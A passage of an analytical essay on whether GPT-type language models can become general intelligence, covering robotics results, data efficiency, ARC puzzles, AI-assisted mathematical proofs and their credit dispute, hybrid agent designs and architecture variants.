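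In some cases a model already has the information but doesn't use it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulation in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When instructed to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot properly with both hands. It had surely come across pot handles in the millions of recipes it had read, so it probably didn't lack a fact about pots. In the same tests, four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to the best specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

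Google DeepMind trains a model specifically for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the company's most capable vision-language-action model so far. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model closes a toolbox lid 93% of the time and sweeps rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, while the earlier model it was compared with scored zero on both.

A humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines sorted metal brackets into containers with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) explains that one model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google hasn't disclosed the number of trials, but if the robot succeeded in 24 out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 85%.

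LeCun's phrase "completely useless" no longer fits these results, but language models are still far too slow for most physical work. Playground reports that the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, and that each success takes 30 minutes and costs $115. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra pauses for several seconds to reason before it moves, and that it is too large to run on the robot.

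This slowness comes partly from the architecture, because a GPT-type model has to run through all its layers for every token. Faster chips and smaller models would reduce the delay, and a slow model can be paired with a fast one that handles quick reactions, as in Google's pair of models. These results don't suggest a fixed limit on how fast a transformer can control a robot. They also can't show that text alone would have been enough, because all these models learned from images too.

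### How many words a child needs

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The gap is now wider for the largest models. LeCun's figure of 20 to 30 trillion tokens corresponds to roughly 15 to 22 trillion words, at least 150,000 times as many as a child needs.

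This comparison is a little unfair to the models, which learn law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages from the same text. It also leaves out everything children learn without words. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests only how well a model can learn language from a child-sized amount of text. Its main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the best entries that year beat those of earlier years and tended to use new training objectives or architectures. Using more computation didn't always help. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the model that won the language-processing contest in the 10-million-word track. It learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, rather than to predict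 the next word, and the choice of words to hide changed as training went on. One sentence can provide many such exercises, which may be why the method suits small amounts of text.

A model trained to fill in gaps has a different objective from a GPT, but it doesn't need different layers. Other strong entries were trained on both objectives, so a model can benefit from gap-filling and still learn to write one token at a time. At least some of the difference in data efficiency therefore comes from the training method.

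BabyLM also tests, on a small scale, whether seeing the world makes language easier to learn, and so far it hasn't. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that competitors have struggled to combine vision and language efficiently, and experiments in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025) confirmed that models trained on both do worse on tests of language alone. This is only weak evidence against LeCun, because the models were small and learned from captioned pictures, whereas a child watches things move, reaches for them and sees what happens.

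### Learning puzzles from scratch

The ARC grid puzzles are a convenient way to test whether transformers need enormous amounts of data because of their architecture, since each puzzle comes with only a few worked examples. If the architecture required that much data, a small transformer trained from scratch on a few puzzles should learn almost nothing.

Vakde's small transformer, which had never seen any text, solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test after learning from only about 1,000 puzzles. It also trained on the test puzzles' worked examples, but not on their answers. It scored 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Another small transformer, called *arc tiny transformer models*, scored 9% at first. It reached 47.75% after further training on the test puzzles' worked examples, using 128 altered versions of each puzzle to help it choose an answer. Much of its success therefore came from changing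 its weights in response to a handful of examples, a kind of learning that supposedly requires huge amounts of data.

Other architectures haven't done clearly better on the same puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the two-level design gave HRM very little advantage over a transformer of similar size. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the model's answers, especially during training. CompressARC, a tiny network designed for grid puzzles, learns each puzzle separately, with no earlier training. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. The transformer also scored 20% when Vakde trained it on one puzzle at a time.

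The small transformers did have some help. Vakde trained them on extra copies of the puzzles with the grids turned or the colours swapped, which in effect taught them that those changes don't matter. Vakde also gave them each cell's row and column, and replacing these with a single number for the cell's place in the sequence cut the score from 44% to 24%. Much of the apparent need for data was therefore a need for the right starting assumptions, which a network must otherwise learn from examples.

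Children may need fewer examples than a GPT partly because evolution has given them useful assumptions about space, objects and other people. A GPT starts from random weights and must learn everything from its training data, so it may be fairer to compare its training with evolution and childhood together. After training, a model can learn some new things very quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

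## Can these models invent, or only recombine what they were taught?

If language models can only apply and combine the human ideas in their training data, more data of any kind would not help them produce a fundamentally new one. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that models have this limit, and that one given everything Einstein knew could not have invented general relativity.

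### The case of general relativity

Zahavy follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds. Deduction is applying a rule to a case. If every key on a ring opens a door in the house, then any one key on the ring does too. Induction is inferring the rule from many cases, as when someone tries twenty of the keys, finds that each opens a door in the house, and concludes that they all do. Abduction is guessing at an explanation for something surprising, as when someone finds an unfamiliar key in a drawer and supposes that the last owner left it.

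Sometimes the explanation is a rule that no earlier theory contained. Zahavy calls inventing such a rule the jump, after a sketch in which Einstein drew discovery as a leap from experience to axioms. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

General relativity began with a puzzle about mass. In Newton's physics, an object's gravitational mass, m_g, determines how hard gravity pulls on it, and its inertial mass, m_i, determines how strongly it resists a push:

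$$m_i a = m_g g$$

Here a is the object's acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to within about one part in a billion, so everything falls at the same rate in a vacuum. Newton's theory didn't explain why the masses are equal. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. If a rocket were accelerating a closed box through empty space, everything a passenger let go of would seem to fall to the floor at the same rate, as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and this equivalence principle became one of the foundations of general relativity.

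Zahavy argues that Einstein can't have reached the equivalence principle by induction, because Newton's theory already fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction wouldn't have worked either, because the principle was a premise of general relativity, not a consequence of an earlier theory. Zahavy concludes that Einstein arrived at it by imagining physical sensations, which a language model has never had.

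The argument about errors shows only that fitting a model to the data would not have produced general relativity. A trained model can also write down and examine hypotheses while it reasons, without needing a prediction error. In Zahavy's own account, Einstein started from a conflict between Newton's forces, which act instantly at a distance, and Maxwell's theory of fields. Zahavy thinks an AI could plausibly find such a conflict in the literature. Zahavy also accepts that the ARC grid puzzles require abduction, since each gives too few examples for statistics. AI systems have become good at these puzzles. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

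The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about sensations. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, answer that claim with the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that energy comes in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. They say he was responding to a mathematical problem, since classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy. Many historians think Planck was mainly trying to explain new measurements and that the infinity became a concern later. On either account, he didn't have to imagine the sensation of heat. Balani and Panda still think language models lack something else, a link between errors in a theory and physical consequences.

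The clearest evidence against Zahavy would be a model trained only on pre-1907 texts that proposed the equivalence principle. A present-day model could also refute him by proposing, while the existing theory still seemed to work, a new physical principle that experiments later confirmed. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) mentions that laboratory tests have confirmed predictions from hypotheses generated by Google's Co-Scientist system. This is successful abduction, but it is weaker evidence because a hypothesis about, say, which existing drug might treat a disease doesn't need new axioms.

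### The invention gap

According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation thinks the leading models can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has stated them formally, but it sees an "invention gap" between this and creating genuinely new ideas. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is meant to test for that gap, and the foundation hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Case and Danger describe the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation.

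A high score on ARC-AGI-4 would be evidence against the invention gap, provided the tasks require new ideas. A model could also provide such evidence by posing a question or defining a concept that nobody had asked it for and that specialists then found useful.

Mathematics provides a partial test of both claims. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, but he says that the need for a jump is universal and that mathematicians make it within "the abstract landscape of formal systems". *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of reasoning can by itself explain where new mathematics comes from. For example, every step of a finished proof is deduction, but someone first has to think of the objects and intermediate results that make those steps possible.

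### Navier–Stokes with a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f$$

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how thick it is) and f is any outside force, such as a propeller. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can "blow up", becoming infinite within a finite time. The official rules allow a proof of blowup to use an outside force, as long as the force itself stays smooth.

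If the force did not have to be smooth, blowup would be easy to produce. We could choose any motion whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force that would cause it. But that force would normally become infinite too. A solution needs a motion whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

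Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces much of the strategy to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method combines an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, into a solution that blows up. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But the combined force was no longer smooth, and nobody had found a way to fix that for Navier–Stokes.

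OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents solved the problem. Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that blowup never happens, while others tried to prove that it can. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem, blowup in the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings and share them between groups.

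A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. As Quanta Magazine explains, Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so people still have to do that.

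The models therefore supplied a construction that specialists had been looking for and a complete proof that it works, while people supplied the problem, the general strategy and a good deal of management. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics but noted that the solution closely follows a strategy suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

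### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been extending the same strategy with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine reports that by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster alleges that news of their progress reached OpenAI, which then adopted their method. Live Science quotes him as saying "it was a bright red flag" to learn that OpenAI was working on the version with a force. Almost nobody else he knew of was using that approach. According to Scientific American, he also claimed that OpenAI's model had finished the work from a single prompt, sent after the news had leaked.

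OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort. It says it heard on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set its new model to work on all the open ones. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's unpublished work, and acknowledges that their result on the Euler equations with a force came first. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the model had solved its own Euler problem by totally different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI also says it is unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

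Both accounts could be mostly true. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their strategy, and the official problem allows a force, so agents with access to the literature could have found the approach without a leak. But even a vague rumour that someone has solved a problem helps, because it suggests that a solution is within reach. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that OpenAI's paper lists only the company as its author, so readers cannot tell who or what contributed each idea.

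The dispute matters a great deal for who deserves credit, but less for whether models can invent. On either account, people devised the main strategy, and models completed a very hard step that people had not.

### Three more results

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, a stronger result than a blow-up that depends on one. The mathematician Terence Tao's November 2026 post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, describes the proof as heavily AI-assisted, and a computer can check one version of it. The two experts chose the problem and worked closely with the models. As an example of what that involved in their earlier work, Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster calling the first proof a model produced "the most horrendous I have ever read".

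Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, working with Anthropic's Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the prime numbers, and holds that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how irregularly the primes can be spread out. Faisal doesn't say how Alpöge and Claude divided the work or whether a computer checked the proof, so the result is hard to use as evidence of what models can do alone.

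Google DeepMind's result, posted on 2 December, concerns number systems in which some numbers can be fully factorised in more than one way. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be broken down further. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group should occur. They predicted, for instance, that in one family of number systems the size of the group would be divisible by 3 about 44% of the time. According to Radar Digital's December 2026 report, a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the conjecture. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems.

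In all four cases, people had stated the problem long before, so none closes the invention gap as the ARC Prize Foundation describes it. The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth solving.

### Signs of a limit

Other evidence fits the view that models mostly extend existing ideas. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Drawing lines through solutions that are whole numbers or fractions can produce more solutions of the same kind. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the others this way, apart from a finite set. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1, because every such solution comes from x = 3, y = 5. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

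Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, published by Quanta Magazine in November, reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. We would expect this from models that are better at applying methods than at inventing them. But it is weak evidence that they can't invent. People took from 2006 to 2024 to raise the record from at least 28 to at least 29, and that slow progress didn't show that mathematicians were unable to think of new methods.

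Studies of research ideas raise a similar doubt. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than people's, without knowing which were which. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas. When reviewers rated the finished projects, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, even on novelty. In Gupta and Pruthi's *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts looked for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents and found that 24% closely paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work.

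The models in those studies were much weaker than the ones that proved theorems in autumn 2026. But Epoch AI found in November that leading models still tended to reuse existing ideas in its research tasks. Those studies also show why first impressions of novelty are unreliable, since a reviewer who doesn't recognise an idea may not have read the paper it came from.

### Deciding in advance what counts as new

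"It only recombines what it was taught" can describe almost any achievement. A Lean proof consists entirely of permitted steps from accepted axioms, so in a loose sense it recombines existing material, whether a person or a model wrote it. If critics define recombination only after seeing a result, no result can count against their claim.

General relativity might not count as invention either if recombining existing ideas is excluded. According to Zahavy's history, Einstein took the suspicion of privileged frames of reference from Ernst Mach, the mathematics of curved space from Marcel Grossmann, and a way of describing energy and momentum from Max von Laue. He modelled the field equation on an older equation for Newtonian gravity. The equivalence principle and the decision to make these pieces fit together were new. A critic who counts this as invention needs to explain why a new construction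 that solves the Navier–Stokes problem does not count.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to define the jump by dividing it into four steps. It tests the first two, which are abandoning a usual answer that no longer fits and finding one that does. The tests are problems in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, where an extra constraint makes the usual answer wrong. In the main test, three commercial models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraint, and switched to the correct alternative in 159 of 162 trials with it. But the researchers supplied the constraints, and the study leaves open whether a model could think of the right ones itself, which is much closer to what Einstein did.

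A more demanding test would be to train a model without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work or anything that builds on it, keep those papers out of its stored copy of the internet, and have it try Navier–Stokes again. If it came up with the layering strategy, or another that worked, the strategy would not have come from them. This would be a far larger version of Gray's experiment, in which small transformers worked out part of a rule that had been left out of their training. The test would be expensive, and removing every trace of the idea would be difficult, but the researchers could agree beforehand on what would count as success.

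Such a test should also compare the model with people. In 2021, when Martínez-Zoroa set out the approach in a doctoral dissertation, most specialists were using computer simulations instead. Nearly every mathematician would have failed to invent that strategy, just as nearly every physicist in 1907 failed to think of the equivalence principle. A model that also fails may still match a well-educated adult, which is all the psychometric definition of AGI requires. The failure would matter more to someone who expects AI to produce scientific revolutions without human help.

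### What the proofs rule out

If the models behind these proofs are GPT-type models, as seems likely, the architecture can do more than repeat or lightly edit its training text. No text contained a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, because nobody had found one. The proofs are also evidence that a system producing one token at a time can sustain a long, original argument, although these systems had help from parallel agents, human direction and proof checkers.

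The results don't show that a GPT-type model can choose a fruitful problem or invent a concept that reorganises a field. But the lack of an example isn't evidence of an architectural limit. As with research reports, the cause could be that training favours problems with checkable answers, and a research community can take years to find out whether a new concept is useful.

Even Zahavy's remedy doesn't require moving away from transformers. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds where they could act out thought experiments, such as cutting the cable of Einstein's lift. His example of a step towards this is Google DeepMind's Genie, which is itself built from transformer layers.

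## Would a GPT-type model be the whole of a general intelligence or one part?

Zahavy's simulated worlds would give the language model something it supposedly lacks. Many researchers expect general intelligence to come from such a combination, with a GPT-type model as one of several parts. Their designs differ mainly in which tasks the model performs.

### A model that proposes and a checker that decides

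In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati argues that language models can't reliably make plans or check them, but are unusually good at coming up with ideas. He therefore recommends treating a model's output as a guess until an external verifier has approved it.

Kambhampati and colleagues turned this advice into a design called LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Suppose someone wants a four-day trip to Rome for under $1,500. The model helps the person fill in missing details, drafts an itinerary and translates it into a form that other programs can read. These programs, called critics, each check one requirement, such as the total cost or whether the flights connect. If a critic finds a fault, the software reports it to the model, which drafts another itinerary. *Robust Planning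 with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) describes a travel-planning version that stops when an itinerary passes every check or after ten rounds.

A checker can make an unreliable model much more useful. If each draft is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the critics never make a mistake, the chance of getting a correct plan within k drafts is

$$P(\text{success})=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each draft has a 5% chance of being a workable plan, ten drafts give a 40% chance of at least one, and feedback from the critics should raise that further. But if the model never produces a workable plan, checking won't help. The critics also have to be accurate. If they wrongly pass one bad plan in twenty, only about half the plans they accept will be right, because 5% of drafts are good and nearly 5% are bad ones that pass.

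Kambhampati was judging models that predate OpenAI's o1. Reasoning models now draft, test and revise within a single chain of thought, so they perform part of this loop themselves.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve divides the work in a similar way to discover algorithms. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores other programs. AlphaEvolve then puts earlier programs from its database in a prompt and has a language model change the code. It compiles the new program, runs the evaluator, and keeps the program if it is correct and scores well. The cycle repeats without changing the model's weights.

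*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies this method to a problem about grids of 0s and 1s. In its simplest form, the problem is to find the most 1s a grid can hold if no two rows and two columns may cross in four 1s. For a three-by-three grid the answer is six. Large grids are much harder, but a short program can check any proposed grid, which is all this kind of search requires. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to write search programs instead of solutions. The language model, which takes a lot of computing power, then only had to design a search that ordinary computers could run with little computing power.

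In AlphaEvolve, people also fixed the rules for choosing which earlier programs to build on. *AgentDiscover* (2026) leaves that choice to the model, which looks through past attempts and decides what to try next. The evaluator is still outside the model, and it is the hardest part to hand over to the model because a model that evaluates its own work may approve mistakes it can't recognise.

### Programs as guesses about a puzzle

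The worked examples in each ARC grid puzzle provide a partial check, since any program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. Many systems therefore have a language model write a program for each puzzle, run it on the examples and revise it. The company Poetiq built one such system around OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that the system also combines several independent runs to make the answer more reliable.

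*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reviews other examples. The first version of Jeremy Berman's system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to evolve a population of programs. It scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-Pub, a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-1, which was the record at the time. Pang added a growing library of reusable code and reached 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

AlexNot, the program by Case and Danger that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, uses no language model in its search. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning a short one that makes few errors. If every output grid is a mirror image of its input, "flip left to right" is a far shorter description than a list of every cell. AlexNot varies and recombines candidate programs, using built-in pattern detectors to help choose which changes to try.

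### LeCun's separate modules

LeCun gives the language model a much smaller role. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent with six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how an action would change it. A cost module scores each predicted state, with lower scores for better states. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their scores, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.

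To plan, the agent looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t),\qquad s_t=W(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

Here s₀ is the state given by perception, a_t is the action at step t, W is the world model and C is the cost. To move a cup across a table, the actor might first propose pushing it. The world model predicts that the cup will tip over, the cost module assigns that outcome a high cost, and the actor changes the plan. Once a plan has a low predicted cost, the agent takes the plan's first action, observes the new state and replans.

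This design lets the same world model serve many goals, since only the cost function has to change. Google DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to predict just what it needed for planning, used a related method to master chess and Go. However, planning can exploit mistakes in the world model. If W wrongly predicts that a cup will balance on its edge, the search may choose that plan because the predicted result scores well on the cost function.

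V-JEPA 2 already plans robot movements in roughly this way. Like V-JEPA 2, LeCun's agent could contain transformer layers without being a GPT-type model.

### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience provides another argument for separate parts. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum, 2023) distinguishes formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using language to get things done in the world. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowing facts and working out what other people think.

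Language and reasoning depend on different networks in the brain. To find the language network, researchers scan people while they read sentences and then lists of made-up words, and look for areas that respond more to the sentences. These areas respond to both speech and writing, in different languages, but much less to arithmetic, music or computer code. Reasoning and unfamiliar problems engage what *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) calls the multiple-demand network.

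Evidence from brain damage is stronger because it shows what people can do without language. *Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that some people with aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke or injury, can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and reason about other people's thoughts. On this view, a language model resembles the brain's language network on its own, so it can be fluent without being able to think and needs other mechanisms for thinking.

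Some researchers dispute the neuroscience. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention critics who think the field relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who question whether the two competences can be separated at all. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) adds that separate networks in adults don't show that language and thought develop separately. For example, a person who loses language at sixty has already used it to learn for decades.

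Even if the brain evidence is right, it may not apply to language models. They are called language models because they are trained on text, and text contains much more than grammar. Any number would be grammatical after "37 × 46 =", but a model has to multiply to predict 1,702. Leading models also learn from images, code and problems with checkable answers. Training can therefore lead one network to develop several kinds of mechanism.

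### Specialised parts inside one network

Researchers can test this by looking for a model's circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network, usually no more than about 5%, that can do a task by itself. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". To test a proposed circuit for this task, researchers replace the activity in the rest of the network with activity recorded while the model processed "The key on the cabinet". If the model still produces "are", the circuit contains what is needed for the task.

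Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Circuits for grammar had little overlap with circuits for reasoning and factual recall, as the brain evidence would suggest. But the grammar circuits also overlapped little with each other, so the models had no single language network. The separation between grammar and the other tasks was clearer when the researchers used one task's circuit to do another task. Circuits from each group did better on other tasks in their own group than on tasks in the other group.

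Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a closer match with the brain in a larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which covered 46 tasks involving language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Tasks that use the same brain network in people tended to use overlapping neurons in the models, while tasks that use different brain networks used different neurons.

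Engineers didn't build these divisions into the models. So even if intelligence needs separate mechanisms for language and reasoning, training can produce both inside one transformer. Mahowald and colleagues had written that such specialised mechanisms might emerge. The studies don't show how well the mechanisms work. A model could have a distinct set of neurons for physical reasoning and still reason badly about physics.

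### Finding the part that does the work

When a system has several parts, its total score doesn't show which parts matter. Researchers can find out with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part and keep everything else the same.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, did this with four versions of an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3. The simplest kept its theory of each game in written notes. The next also had to maintain a world model, a program that simulates the game. The third also received regular instructions to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to check it by replaying past moves and comparing its predictions with what had happened. All four could write and run code. The table shows their average scores on the 25 public games.

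| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | World model | With simplification | With simplification and replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a world model lowered the score in three of the four rows. The version with replay checks scored highest in every row, but it used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with notes. A better model with more reasoning effort made a much bigger difference, raising the average score of the four versions from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row.

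Each version played each game only once, so small gaps mean little. In the bottom row, the version with replay checks got stuck on one game and scored about 5% on it, although it had done far better with the other settings. Scoring 5% instead of 95% on one game lowers a 25-game average by 3.6 points, more than the 2.3-point gap between replay checks and notes in that row.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, a newer version with only notes finished every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. These games therefore didn't require a separate world model. This is only weak evidence against LeCun, whose main concern is the physical world, where no short program can capture everything that matters. The experiment also couldn't measure how much the parts shared by every version helped, such as saved files and the ability to run code.

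Parts can depend on each other too. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games with a world model and a purpose-built memory. When plain text files replaced that memory, the score fell to 38.4%, below the 41.7% of a baseline with neither addition. The world model seems to have helped only when the agent could store and retrieve what it had learned.

For this reason, the losses from removing each part needn't add up to the total. In the travel example, a model and a perfect checker together produced a correct plan 40% of the time. Removing the checker lowers that rate by 35 points, and removing the model lowers it by all 40. Those losses total 75 points, so neither part has a fixed share of the success.

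The 2026 ARC Prize entries fit this pattern. Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, had independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, then had another agent inspect and revise their answers. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. The components are still not equally replaceable, because the system could not have written the programs without its language model. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, also found that no single component was enough by itself.

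Other systems do have parts that matter more than the rest. In *ARCANA* (2026), a small system for ARC-AGI-2, removing one component lowered accuracy by 10.8%, and removing the step that trains the network on each new puzzle lowered it by 7.5%.

Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and the pair scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. How much AlexNot contributed depends on what NVARC scores alone. NVIDIA gives that score as 24.03%, which would make AlexNot's contribution 7.5 points, but IntuitionLabs lists it as 27.64%, which would reduce the contribution to 3.9. Only a run of NVARC alone on the same puzzles, with the same time limit, would settle this. Either gain took little computing time, since AlexNot got through all 240 puzzles in under five minutes. Case and Danger don't recommend going back to AI without neural networks.

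### When the architecture itself changes

Developers can also put new parts inside the network. Attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory. Fichtl and colleagues report that Jamba, which mixes attention with Mamba's running summaries, needs 4 gigabytes for 256,000 tokens, while a comparable transformer needs 32. But a summary of fixed size can lose details such as a name or number from much earlier in the text. MiniMax-01 keeps some layers of full attention because its layers that use less memory are poor at finding such details.

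Looped models run the text through the same layers several times. Using four layers eight times gives 32 steps of computation but requires storing only four layers' worth of weights. If the number of loops is fixed, the model is a deep transformer whose layers share weights. If the model can loop more for harder problems, its depth is no longer fixed, so the theorem about a single pass doesn't apply. In the cup problem, each extra loop could double the number of swaps the model can follow.

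Diffusion text models depart further from GPT. In a common version, training hides random tokens in a text and the model learns to fill them in. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and repeats the process for the remaining blanks. It might produce 1,000 tokens in 50 passes, where a GPT would need 1,000 passes. Using fewer passes makes it faster but allows fewer steps in sequence. If the number of passes did not grow with the length of the text, the total depth would be fixed and the limit on a single pass would apply again.

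| Design | Attention to earlier text | Writes one token at a time | GPT-type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | In some layers | Yes | Borderline |
| Looped, fixed number of loops | In every layer | Yes | Yes |
| Looped, variable number of loops | In every layer | Yes | Borderline |
| Text diffusion | In every layer, and to later text too | No | No |

Scores alone can't show whether such a change matters. Inception is known for text diffusion, and ARC Prize lists its Mercury 3 Preview at 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 95.8% for GPT-6.2. But Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3%, so the gap could easily come from size or training. A hybrid's new layers would be essential to an ability if an equally well-trained pure transformer lacked it, but would only have saved money if both models had it.

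### How much of the dispute is about words

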